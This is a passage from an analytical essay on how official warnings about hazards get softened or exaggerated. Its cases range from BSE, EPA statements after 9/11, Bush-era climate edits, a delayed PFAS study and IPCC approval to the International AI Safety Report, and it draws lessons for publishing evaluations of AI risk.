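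Whether the reassurance caused particular deaths is still disputed. To decide what had influenced the victims, the trial court used a social-science model of how communities form shared beliefs, while the appeal court relied on generalizations from ordinary experience (Crispi 2018, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*). Civil judges have also disagreed. One ordered the government to compensate several families (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*), but appeal judges in another case found no certain evidence that the reassurances had affected what seven young people did (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake*).

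The softening is much clearer than its effect. Boschi told the meeting that nobody could exclude a large earthquake, but residents heard that there was no danger. He later said that the meeting's purpose had been to calm the population, and that the scientists hadn't understood this at the time. Calming people frightened by an unreliable forecaster was a legitimate aim. Officials could have done this by explaining that nobody can predict earthquakes, which was true and would also have given residents reason to doubt any promise of safety.

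The prosecution may have made other experts less willing to speak. Before the trial began, Boschi said he had stopped giving journalists his opinion and that "scientists have to shut up". A scientist who fears prosecution for wrongly reassuring people can avoid that risk by warning them, but saying nothing is even easier.

### What false alarms cost

A body that warned at every 2% chance would be wrong nearly every time, and people might stop listening. American tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three quarters of them are false alarms.

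In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 to test whether they killed more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false, with other factors held constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. This is the best evidence that false alarms can kill people, although Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

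The same study gives little support for warning less often. Forecasters can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more tornadoes or warning later. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size, and concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by trading one for the other.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning, asked what each had done, and compared the answers with the share of the county's warnings that had been false over three years. People took less protective action where that share was higher. They estimated that where it was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39%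 lower.

Nearly two thirds of the respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the actual share of false alarms did not significantly predict how common people thought they were. False alarms seem unlikely to reduce trust among people who hardly notice them, so counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

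Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the average share in these counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. With so few counties where warnings were reliable, the surveys could easily have missed a moderate effect.

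*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports on a survey of 997 people in the Kyushu region of Japan. Residents who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, regardless of the actual false alarm rate. The effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or at ease when a flood did not come.

These studies suggest that false alarms probably reduce trust somewhat in some places, though nobody has established by how much. Loss of trust is therefore a better reason for official caution than panic is. But an official body can also lose trust by reassuring people. Clarke describes how the US Army insisted that no chemical could escape while it was destroying its old weapons, but mustard gas and sarin then escaped. Many people stopped believing the Army's promises and may not believe it in a real emergency.

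The tornado results may not apply well to AI. A tornado warning soon expires, and people can then see whether a tornado came. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon may never be shown to be right or wrong, especially if the developer responds with effective safeguards. Readers would then have to judge the warning by its reasons. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a warning that had reasonable grounds but did not come true, and 35% described one that had no just cause. A testing institute can help the public tell a reasonable warning from an unjustified one by publishing its evidence with the warning.

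### When the warning brings about the harm

Unlike an earthquake warning, a warning that a bank may fail can cause the failure. Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1 each. It holds $20 in cash and has lent the other $80 to sound borrowers, but it could raise only $50 by selling those loans quickly. If 20 or fewer depositors want their money, the bank can pay them from its cash. If everyone comes at once, the first 70 get their dollar and the last 30 get nothing. A depositor who expects a rush should therefore join it, even if they know the loans are sound.

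The people in that queue are acting rationally, and their situation resembles the conditions for real panic because their chance to get out is disappearing and the last to leave lose everything. Quarantelli leaves out financial panics, so his findings don't reassure a bank regulator. Before 2000, when people feared that computers would fail at the change of date, Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, worried that customers would rush to withdraw their money. Clarke cites this as an example of officials expecting panic too readily, but Greenspan had better reason to expect it than most of them.

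A public warning can change the probability of harm, which the warning rule in the previous section treated as fixed. If a bank has a 5% chance of failing on its own and a public warning would raise this to 50%, few benefits to depositors could outweigh the additional 45 percentage points of risk. A private warning to the bank, or to a central bank that can lend it cash, might instead lower the risk below 5%. Deposit insurance also helps, because people who know they will be repaid have less reason to rush to withdraw their money.

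Some findings about AI could belong in this category. If a test showed that a model could break into a particular bank's software, customers might withdraw their money before anyone had attacked it. As with the chatbot flaws that UK AISI reports privately, it would be reasonable to tell the bank first and publish once it has repaired the software. Until then, people who know about the flaw can move their money or sell their shares before others learn of it. A private warning should therefore go to as few people as the repair requires and include a date for publication.

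A fall in an AI company's share price after a public warning is usually a correction rather than panic. If an evaluation shows that a product is more dangerous than investors thought, the old price was too high. Withholding the result delays the loss and shifts part of it to people who buy the shares in the meantime. A falling price can do wider damage if it forces heavily indebted investors to sell other assets. An official who expects this could warn financial regulators shortly before publishing, or publish while the markets are closed.

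## Which official warnings were softened before AI?

The reassurances at L'Aquila lasted about a week, whereas British ministers and officials reassured the public about the cattle disease BSE for seven years. A judge then spent more than two years investigating why they had done so.

### Mad cow disease in Britain

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In February 1989 a group of experts led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood told the government that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Later that year ministers banned brain, spinal cord and some other cattle organs from human food in case they carried the infection, but kept insisting in public that beef was safe.

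In 1990 a cat developed a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might spread between species in a way that scrapie, the long-established sheep disease, did not. Sir Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, responded by stating that beef was safe to eat. The Telegraph quotes the later inquiry's criticism that he "was in no position to allay that concern" and avoided it by talking only about beef. He also didn't explain that he considered beef safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts that might be infectious. Acheson may have believed his statement, but the inquiry thought it likely to give "false reassurance".

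On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans as variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which has killed 178 people in Britain. The BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded that the government had not lied. Officials thought the risk to humans was remote, so they were preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. After the announcement, the public felt betrayed by the government and lost confidence in its statements about risk.

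The inquiry also found that nobody had told the people enforcing the precautions that human lives might depend on them. A slaughterhouse worker who thought the rules were about cattle health would have had less reason to remove every piece of spinal cord, so the reassurance may have increased the risk to people.

Phillips concluded that the agriculture ministry did not have a policy of favouring producers at the expense of consumers, though many people had suspected it of protecting farmers. He didn't criticize the timing of the final announcement either. A minister reading from his summary told the House of Commons that scientists had linked the human disease to BSE as early as was reasonably possible (Hansard, 2000). *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* (Farrar and Davis, 2000) also attributes the long wait to the difficulty of the science.

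This evidence is an inquiry's finding, the second of the four grades set out earlier, and it is about as strong as evidence of that grade gets. The inquiry cost £27 million and produced 16 volumes. According to the London Review of Books' *The BSE Inquiry*, it also published its witness statements and transcripts, so anyone who doubts Phillips's reading can check it against them.

### New York's air after 11 September 2001

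The collapse of the World Trade Center covered Lower Manhattan in dust that contained asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. A week later Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) that the EPA did not have the data to support that statement.

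On 18 September, when Whitman spoke, EPA had no results for dioxin or PCBs, two groups of toxic chemicals, and had not begun to measure fine particles. Laboratories could not read 24 of the 69 air samples collected by 17 September for a sensitive asbestos test, because dust had clogged the filters. More than a quarter of the settled dust samples contained more than 1% asbestos, the level EPA was using to indicate significant risk. That threshold was the smallest amount that one type of microscope could measure and had no medical basis. An EPA expert wrote on 19 September that 1% was "not a safe level of asbestos".

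EPA officials later told the inspectors that "safe" had referred only to the long-term risk from asbestos in outdoor air, for healthy adults who were not working at the disaster site. Of these limits, the press releases generally mentioned only the exclusion of workers at the site.

The White House had a large part in the wording. On 12 September an EPA official told senior colleagues by email to clear all statements to the media through the National Security Council. A contact at the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) handled the clearance. The inspectors found the draft of a press release that EPA issued on 16 September, the day before many people returned to work in the financial district. The CEQ contact had suggested changes to the release, and EPA made all of them.

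| Draft of the press release | Version that EPA issued |
|---|---|
| Dust on Water Street showed higher levels of asbestos in EPA's tests | Outdoor air met workplace standards and was "not a cause for public concern" |
| Seven samples contained 2.1 to 3.3% asbestos, and EPA defines material with 1% as asbestos-containing | The samples contained "small percentages", "slightly above" the 1% trigger |
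| The samples raised a concern for cleanup workers and for people returning to offices near Water Street | Nothing on this |
| Nothing on this | A workplace-safety official said it was "safe for New Yorkers to go back to work" |

The measurements are the same in both versions, but few people would describe two or three times the threshold as "slightly above" it. A reader who compared only the numbers would have missed the softening.

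EPA thought residents should hire professional cleaners with asbestos training. The head of its press office told the inspectors that this advice was in a press release until the CEQ contact removed it. She had also considered including information about the health risks of fine dust to sensitive people, but the contact discouraged her, saying that anything about health should come from New York. Many residents returned to their homes before EPA began its own cleanup programme, and a study indicated that most had not followed the recommended cleaning procedures. They might not have hired professionals even if EPA had advised it.

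EPA's chief of staff told the inspectors that the White House gave final approval to the releases, and that the people preparing them considered national security and the desire to reopen Wall Street. This is unusually direct evidence of an economic motive, but it doesn't show how much that motive mattered or that any company asked for the changes. CEQ officials chose not to meet the inspectors. The Associated Press reported that President Bush's senior environmental adviser publicly defended the White House's involvement on national security grounds.

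EPA's acting head replied that coordination with the White House was normal in such a catastrophe, and that the inspectors had paid too much attention to press releases. EPA had put its monitoring data on a public website, and the inspectors found no evidence that it had tried to conceal results. The following month, a Senate committee report found that neither EPA nor the White House had acted inappropriately. The committee's Republican chairman, James Inhofe, had ordered the review after dismissing a request for a hearing as "strictly political", according to the Center for Effective Government's *Committee Report Finds No EPA Fault After 9/11* (2003).

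Later evidence partly supports Whitman's reassurance. A draft EPA evaluation concluded that, after the first few days, outdoor air was unlikely to harm people in the area, except workers at the site who had no respirators. In early results from one study of rescue and recovery workers, 78% had suffered lung ailments, but EPA's press releases had generally told those workers to take precautions. Whitman's claim may have been roughly right for most New Yorkers outdoors, but she could not have known that on 18 September, and the public had no way to tell that she didn't know.

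The edits of 16 September belong in the strongest grade because the drafts are on the record. EPA also softened a 13 September release by deleting a statement that it considered even low levels of asbestos hazardous in this situation. The inspectors found both versions of that release but no record of who made the changes or why.

### Climate reports and a former oil lobbyist

CEQ also edited federal reports on climate change. Its chief of staff from 2001, Philip Cooney, was a lawyer who had worked for more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, most recently as leader of its climate team. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007) examines his changes to drafts of the strategic plan for federal climate research that the government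 published in July 2003.

One draft from October 2002 said that "Warming temperatures will also affect Arctic land areas," and Cooney changed "will" to "may". Elsewhere he changed "demonstrated" to "indicated" in a statement about what climate models had shown. CEQ also changed "severe" impacts to "significant (positive or negative)" ones. The committee counted at least 181 edits that exaggerated or emphasized scientific uncertainty and at least 113 that played down the human role in warming. Dozens of each kind, but not all, appeared in the final plan.

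Some of these edits look trivial, and a careful scientist might have made a few of them. Rick Piltz, who had worked on the research programme, told the committee that the draft was already cautious and that the edits together made the science seem less certain than it was.

Other documents suggest that officials wanted changes to avoid bad press. When EPA was preparing a general report on the American environment, a White House budget official warned Cooney that the climate section would probably "generate negative press coverage", even though its information was generally not new. The White House then insisted on such extreme edits that the head of EPA removed the section.

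Officials also controlled which scientists the public heard. Staff at the federal weather and oceans agency had to send interview requests about climate to CEQ for approval. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the White House and the Commerce Department steered journalists towards scientists who saw no link between warming and stronger hurricanes. At NASA, press officers refused to let the climate scientist James Hansen speak to National Public Radio. One of them warned of "dire consequences" if he gave the interview, according to a colleague's sworn statement.

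Cooney testified that his edits relied on a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences, and that they were recommendations the head of the research programme could reject. The Academy had acknowledged that natural variability might explain a significant part of recent warming. But the committee found that Cooney quoted the Academy's doubts while deleting or weakening its main conclusions. It also found a form on which he had approved the plan, and an email from him asking for assurance that CEQ's comments were in the final version.

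Republicans on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform disagreed with the Democratic majority's report. Their *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (2007) called it a "partisan diatribe" that made exaggerated claims from selective passages of testimony. This criticism is a good reason for caution about the majority's broadest conclusion, that the administration had systematically misled the public. It does less to undermine the account of the edits, since anyone can compare the drafts.

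The oil industry's responsibility is much harder to establish. The committee argued that CEQ's edits followed the same strategy as a 1998 American Petroleum Institute plan, which aimed to make average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science. That shows a resemblance, but Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the industry acted to bring about the change.

The closest thing to such evidence concerns an earlier government study of how climate change might affect the United States. CEQ deleted nine references to it from drafts of the plan. Cooney said he thought the government couldn't mention the study because of a legal settlement with the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group with some oil-industry funding. But the group had withdrawn its lawsuit without any agreement, and a White House colleague had told Cooney so in March 2003. It is unclear whether the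 lawsuit was his actual reason for the deletions or an excuse.

The New York Times reported on Cooney's edits in June 2005, using documents that Piltz had supplied. Cooney resigned two days later, and ExxonMobil hired him soon afterwards. Because documents show the edits, the evidence for them is in the strongest grade. The claim that he made them on behalf of the industry is an inference from his career. He might instead have kept the opinions he formed while working in it, as Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict.

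### A study of PFAS chemicals

Companies use PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. In early 2018 the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), part of the US health department, was preparing to publish a draft toxicological profile of four of them, which reviewed the evidence of harm and estimated how much exposure is safe. EPA's chief of staff noted that ATSDR's estimate was ten times lower than EPA's own.

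On 30 January an official in the White House budget office forwarded an email from an unidentified White House aide. In the email, which Snider (2018) reported for Politico, the aide predicted that public, media and congressional reaction would be "huge" and the impact on EPA and the Defense Department "extremely painful". The aide complained that the two agencies could not get ATSDR to realize what a "public relations nightmare" the study could become. The Defense Department's firefighting foam contained the chemicals, and in March the department told Congress about 126 facilities where nearby water exceeded the existing safety guidelines.

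The message reached three political appointees at EPA. One recommended that the White House budget office coordinate a review by other agencies, and another said his office would discuss the matter with the Defense Department. More than three months later, ATSDR still had not published and had no date for doing so.

Halpern (2018), in *Bipartisan Outrage as EPA, White House Try to Cover Up Chemical Health Assessment*, describes this as a successful attempt to stop the study. He was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group that had obtained the emails, and his summary of them is less conclusive. It includes no order to ATSDR to withhold anything, and an earlier exchange shows that EPA's career staff, as well as its political appointees, had some scientific disagreements with ATSDR. Reviewing a draft that contradicts another agency's safety advice is normal. But Halpern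 argues that scientists can't criticize an unpublished study, and that agencies should release such drafts when they send them for review. That would have let the scientific argument go ahead without keeping the results from people who were drinking the water.

The Union of Concerned Scientists obtained the emails almost by accident, through a Freedom of Information Act request about EPA's plan to restrict the kinds of science it would use in its decisions. The group received them in mid-April, according to The Allegheny Front, and Politico published its story on 14 May. Members of both parties demanded the study's release, and ATSDR published the draft on 20 June. The Hill's *Federal agency releases 'public relations nightmare' water contaminant study* reports the study's finding that two of the chemicals could be harmful at levels seven to ten times lower than EPA had estimated.

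The officials' own words show that they feared publicity. The inference that this fear caused the delay of almost five months is fairly strong, because ATSDR had no publication date until the emails became public. The evidence that the chemical industry influenced the study is weaker. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Try to Cover Up Chemical Health Assessment* reports that one of EPA's top aides met the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, the day after the email. The timing doesn't establish what they discussed or whether it affected the study.

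### Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse

On 20 January 2026 the British government published *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security*, a national security assessment of what would happen if major ecosystems collapsed. The environment department led the work, with expertise from the Ministry of Defence and the Joint Intelligence Committee, according to The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'*. The assessment states with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is "on a pathway to collapse". Confidence in the timing is low, but the assessment describes a realistic possibility that some coral reefs and northern forests will start to collapse from 2030. It also states that Britain would be unlikely to maintain its food security if ecosystem collapse led countries to compete for food.

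The government had planned to publish the assessment in October 2025, before the COP30 climate summit. The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds* repeats a report that the government held it back because its conclusions were "too negative". Monbiot (2026), in the opinion column *30 x Never*, blames Downing Street and mentions a second apparent reason, that the assessment would draw attention to the government's failure to act. Monbiot is a longstanding critic of government environmental policy. *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, from the security think tank RUSI, is more restrained, saying that Downing Street "reportedly" delayed the assessment.

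The assessment became public after Ruth Chambers of Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, made a freedom of information request. CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, noted in *Landmark national security report on biodiversity loss released with little public attention* that the government released it with no press briefing and apparently no comment from a minister. The World Economic Forum in Davos was dominating the news at the time.

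The government may also have shortened the text. Monbiot cites a report in The Times that the full version warned about shrinking Himalayan glaciers. According to that warning, the loss of river water would "almost certainly escalate tensions" between China, India and Pakistan, and could lead to nuclear war. In *Averting the path to disaster*, Perkins (2026), a Member of Parliament, cites a similar account by ITV News and compares it with the more general public version, in which countries compete for farmland, food and water.

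Diplomacy could justify that cut, because publishing a prediction about nuclear war between three foreign countries might damage relations with all of them and reveal what British intelligence thinks of their governments. Intelligence assessments normally go to ministers and senior officials, so releasing even a shortened one was unusual. But diplomacy would not justify withholding the whole assessment for three months, since the government later published most of the alarming judgements in it. It also would not justify a cut made to hide a failure of domestic policy.

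The government also described the assessment in milder terms than the findings themselves. *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, quotes the government's statement that the assessment highlighted "opportunities for innovation, green finance and global partnerships". The government also stressed that the assessment was a planning tool based on a reasonable worst case and not a prediction. That caveat is fair, and ministers could have included it in October. Some outside organizations had concerns about the methodology, but none of the reports about Downing Street's objections mention a scientific problem.

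It is on the record that the report was published after a freedom of information request. The claims about motive and most of the details of what was missing come from anonymous sources in the press, the third grade of evidence. Comparing the published and unredacted versions could establish what was missing. Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse* (2026) reports that Polanski, the leader of the Green Party, was still calling for the unredacted version in September 2026.

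### Did the World Health Organization exaggerate the 2009 influenza pandemic?

By contrast, critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating the threat when it declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009. Several governments had contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. Most infections turned out to be mild, and many countries had large quantities of vaccine left over.

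A year later Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the British Medical Journal that some experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that made influenza drugs. WHO had not published these ties with the guidance. It had also kept secret who sat on the emergency committee that advised its director-general, Margaret Chan, on the declaration. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticized the secrecy and accused health authorities of exaggerating the danger.

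Critics also pointed out that WHO had changed its description of a pandemic shortly before declaring one. Until May 2009, a page on its website had described a pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. Removing that phrase made it look as though WHO had lowered its threshold for declaring a pandemic. WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal definition, which depended on how far a new virus had spread. Chan denied that commercial interests had influenced her decision. WHO said it had withheld the names of the committee's members to protect them from outside pressure, and it published the names when the committee finished its work in 2010.

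In 2011, a review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, though it criticized WHO for secrecy about its advisers and for failing to measure the pandemic's severity properly. WHO had convened the review itself, so a sceptic might give its verdict less weight, but no critic had produced a draft or a witness showing that someone strengthened the warning to sell medicine.

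The death toll doesn't show whether the warning was inflated either. Researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between roughly 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, so the alarm looks excessive only if we count the 18,500 or so deaths that laboratories confirmed. WHO also had to decide in June, before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be. The payments to the experts are documented, but the claim that the experts inflated the warning is inferred from their motive. The case against Cooney is stronger because his edits at least show what changed.

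WHO's reason for keeping the committee members' names secret had some merit, because drug companies might otherwise have lobbied them. But the secrecy also prevented the public from checking whether members already had ties to those companies. WHO could have partly addressed both concerns by publishing a summary of the members' financial interests without their names.

### Which methods recur?

The five cases of softening involved fairly few methods. In the table, "reported" means the claim depends on anonymous sources in the press, and a dash means the evidence does not show the method.

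| Method | BSE | New York air | Climate reports | PFAS study | Ecosystem assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a caution | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Reported |
| Adding reassurance or doubt | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Changing a text during political clearance | – | Yes | Yes | – | Reported |
| Delaying publication | – | – | – | Probable | Reported |
| Removing a whole section | – | – | Yes | – | – |
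| Deciding who may speak | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Best evidence | Inquiry finding | Drafts | Drafts | Emails | Anonymous sources |

Leaving out a caution is the most common method and one of the easiest to defend, because every remaining sentence can be true. There is no good evidence that anyone falsified a measurement in any of the five cases. Someone checking an official assessment for softening should therefore look first at its qualifications and adjectives, and at what its authors knew but left out.

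Companies are less prominent in these cases than theories of regulatory capture might suggest. The officials who intervened were mostly protecting the government from embarrassment, from a public reaction they feared or, in the PFAS case, from the cost of pollution it had helped cause. Only the climate edits involve someone with a long career in the affected industry, and nobody has shown that the industry asked for a particular change. Companies may appear less involved partly because freedom of information laws apply to government emails but not to companies' internal ones.

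These cases can't show how common softening is, because we know only about the ones that came to light. Five known cases would imply about ten in total if half of all softened warnings are exposed, but 250 if only one in fifty is. Nobody knows the actual exposure rate, or how many official warnings appeared over the same period without interference.

Some softened warnings are also more likely to be exposed than others. The PFAS emails became public because a campaign group asked for documents about something else, and the climate drafts because an insider passed them to a newspaper. An official who quietly leaves out a warning to avoid trouble, as in Leaver's model of self-censorship, creates no earlier draft to leak. Governments are also more likely to hold an inquiry if people have died, so a softened warning about a hazard that never materialized will probably remain unknown. False alarms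 are visible to everyone, so a count of five softened warnings and one allegedly inflated one can't establish which is more common.

Surveys of officials can find cases that never reached the press. The House committee cites one by the Union of Concerned Scientists, in which 150 federal climate scientists reported at least 435 incidents of political interference over five years. Of those who responded, 46% had perceived or experienced pressure to remove terms such as "climate change" from their communications. But scientists who had experienced interference had more reason to reply, and the survey relied on their own judgement of what counted as interference. The survey suggests that the edits to the strategic plan were not isolated, but it doesn't give a reliable rate of interference, even for climate science.

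## What happens to the wording when governments must agree on it?

White House officials edited climate reports in private. International bodies often let governments change a text openly, and some require every government to agree on it. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body of 195 governments that reviews climate research. The two main international reports on AI risk avoid the IPCC's method, while the declarations from AI summits depend entirely on agreement between governments.

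### How governments approve a climate report

The long chapters of an IPCC report belong to the scientists who write them. The short Summary for Policymakers, which far more people read, goes through line-by-line approval, in which government delegates must agree on every sentence. The process has roughly six steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline of the report.
2. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them.
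3. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors answer each comment in writing.
4. The authors prepare a final draft of the summary, and governments send comments on it.
5. At the approval session, a chair puts one sentence at a time on a screen. Delegates propose changes, and the authors check each proposal against the chapters. If the delegates can't agree, a smaller group negotiates new wording and brings it back. The chair moves on when nobody objects.
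6. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without debating its sentences. The authors then adjust the chapters where they don't match the approved summary.

Authors can reject a change that contradicts the chapters, which makes it hard for a government to insert a false statement, but they have much less power to keep a true statement that a government wants removed. If each of 100 governments had an independent 1% chance of refusing a particular sentence, all of them would accept it only about 37% of the time. Real governments object in groups, so the odds differ, but requiring every government to agree clearly favours wording that none of them objects to.

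### The 2014 mitigation summary

In April 2014, representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin for six days to approve a summary of a report on how to limit climate change (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014*, 2014). The report had 235 authors and more than 2,000 pages (Knopf, 2014), and the summary had 33 pages.

An earlier draft had leaked to the press. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, compared it with the approved version and found that governments had deleted or changed several paragraphs and figures. The most conspicuous deletions were figures and text that sorted countries into four income groups.

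This grouping mattered because the 1992 UN climate convention placed its main duties on a fixed list of industrialized countries that did not include China. Governments were negotiating a new agreement for 2015, and a chart of emissions by income would have drawn attention to countries that had grown richer since 1992. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reports that a chart missing from the summary showed that much of the recent emissions growth came from Asia. Shreekant Gupta, one of the report's coordinating lead authors, cites newspaper reports that developing countries objected to graphs of emission trends. These countries feared the graphs would help industrialized countries, which they held historically responsible for climate change, reframe the argument.

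Some authors protested. Carbon Brief reports that the economist Robert Stavins was surprised that governments insisted on detailed changes for "purely political, as opposed to scientific" reasons. He wrote that delegates would approve the section he had worked on, about international cooperation, only after deleting almost three quarters of its text. The philosopher John Broome accused government officials of having "mutilated" the summary. King reports in *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* that Broome blamed a coalition led by Saudi Arabia.

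The leaked draft is evidence of the strongest grade that the cuts were made, and Broome's charge against Saudi Arabia is named testimony. It is less clear whether the cuts softened the report. Three other authors, led by Navroz Dubash, argued in the journal *Science* that choosing how to group countries is itself political, so delegates who rejected the income groups weren't simply rejecting facts. The deleted information also remained in the chapters. The argument in Berlin was mostly about who should bear responsibility for climate change, so the episode is weak evidence that governments play down how dangerous it is.

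Mach and colleagues (2016) compared eight IPCC summaries before and after governments approved them, and all eight had become longer. The four summaries from 2007 grew from an average of 5,572 words to 7,270, an increase of about 30%. Longer summaries aren't necessarily franker, since delegates can add qualifications as well as findings, but the increase shows that approval does more than remove text.

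### Does approval bind governments?

Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that a government can't easily dispute a finding that its own delegates have accepted. The strongest example is from February 2007, when every government in the IPCC approved the statement that warming of the climate system is "unequivocal". This put the American administration on record as accepting the finding, although its officials had been adding doubt to federal climate reports.

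Approving a report's summary makes it embarrassing for a government to deny the science, but the government can still ignore it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it.

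### Do scientists soften their own warnings?

Ending line-by-line approval wouldn't remove every pressure towards mild wording. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to choose the less alarming estimate even when no government is involved. They attribute this to professional norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation, which can make a dramatic result look unscientific. A researcher may therefore demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for a dull one, even if they believe it.

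Brysse and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of earlier IPCC predictions with what happened. The clearest case is sea level, which rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, according to satellite measurements. The IPCC's best estimate for the period had been less than 2. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than most models had predicted. They found some predictions that were too high, but fewer of them.

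Two or three underestimates can't establish a general bias, because a critic could list overestimates too. In 2007 an IPCC chapter claimed, without a sound basis, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was not in the summary that governments had approved, and the IPCC had to disown it in 2010. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) provides a broader test, using 17 predictions of global temperature. After adjustment for differences between predicted and actual emissions and other influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 were consistent with the warming that followed. The case for "least drama" is therefore reasonably good for ice and sea level, but poor for temperature, which climate scientists have modelled most.

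Most questions in AI assessments are more like predicting ice sheets than predicting temperature, because the evidence is patchy and experts disagree about the mechanism. If Brysse and colleagues are right, assessments are likely to be most cautious on these questions. No one has yet compared enough official predictions about AI with outcomes to test this.

### The International AI Safety Report

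The International AI Safety Report gives governments a much weaker role than the IPCC does. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations sat on an advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but they gave "technical feedback only" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers jointly had full discretion over the content, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had ultimate responsibility.

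Companies also commented on the draft. After subject experts read early drafts, the writers sent a combined draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. About 30 organizations are listed as civil society, although one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry.

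Consulting the companies is useful because their staff can correct mistakes about systems that outsiders know only from published documents. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels seek private-sector insights but avoid conflicts of interest. The companies could also use the review to argue that unwelcome evidence is too weak to include. Bengio and colleagues name the reviewers but don't publish what each one asked for, so readers can't check whether any company changed the text. The IPCC does better by publishing the review comments on its drafts and the authors' replies.

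Britain has the most obvious influence on the report of any government. UK AISI supplied nine of the 14 named members of the secretariat, and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, supplied the rest. The British government also owns the copyright, though its licence lets anyone reuse the text. None of this gives Britain control over the findings, but it might be hard to continue the report if Britain withdrew its staff.

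The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, whereas the previous one also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The scope was narrowed to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. Nothing suggests that a company asked for the change, though some AI companies may have welcomed the removal of copyright, since publishers and artists were suing them over it. A company that wanted to reassure its customers would be unlikely to emphasize the risks that remained, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control.

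The United States did not back the 2026 edition, although the Commerce Department's name had been on the previous one. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts of the new edition but declined to sign the final version. Their reason is unknown. They may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of the administration's wider withdrawal from international arrangements at the time, including the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

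The refusal somewhat reduced the report's authority, since most of the leading developers are American. But under line-by-line approval, the United States could have vetoed any sentence instead of only deciding whether to add its name. The writers would then have had to weaken whatever the Americans disliked, or publish no summary at all.

### The UN's scientific panel

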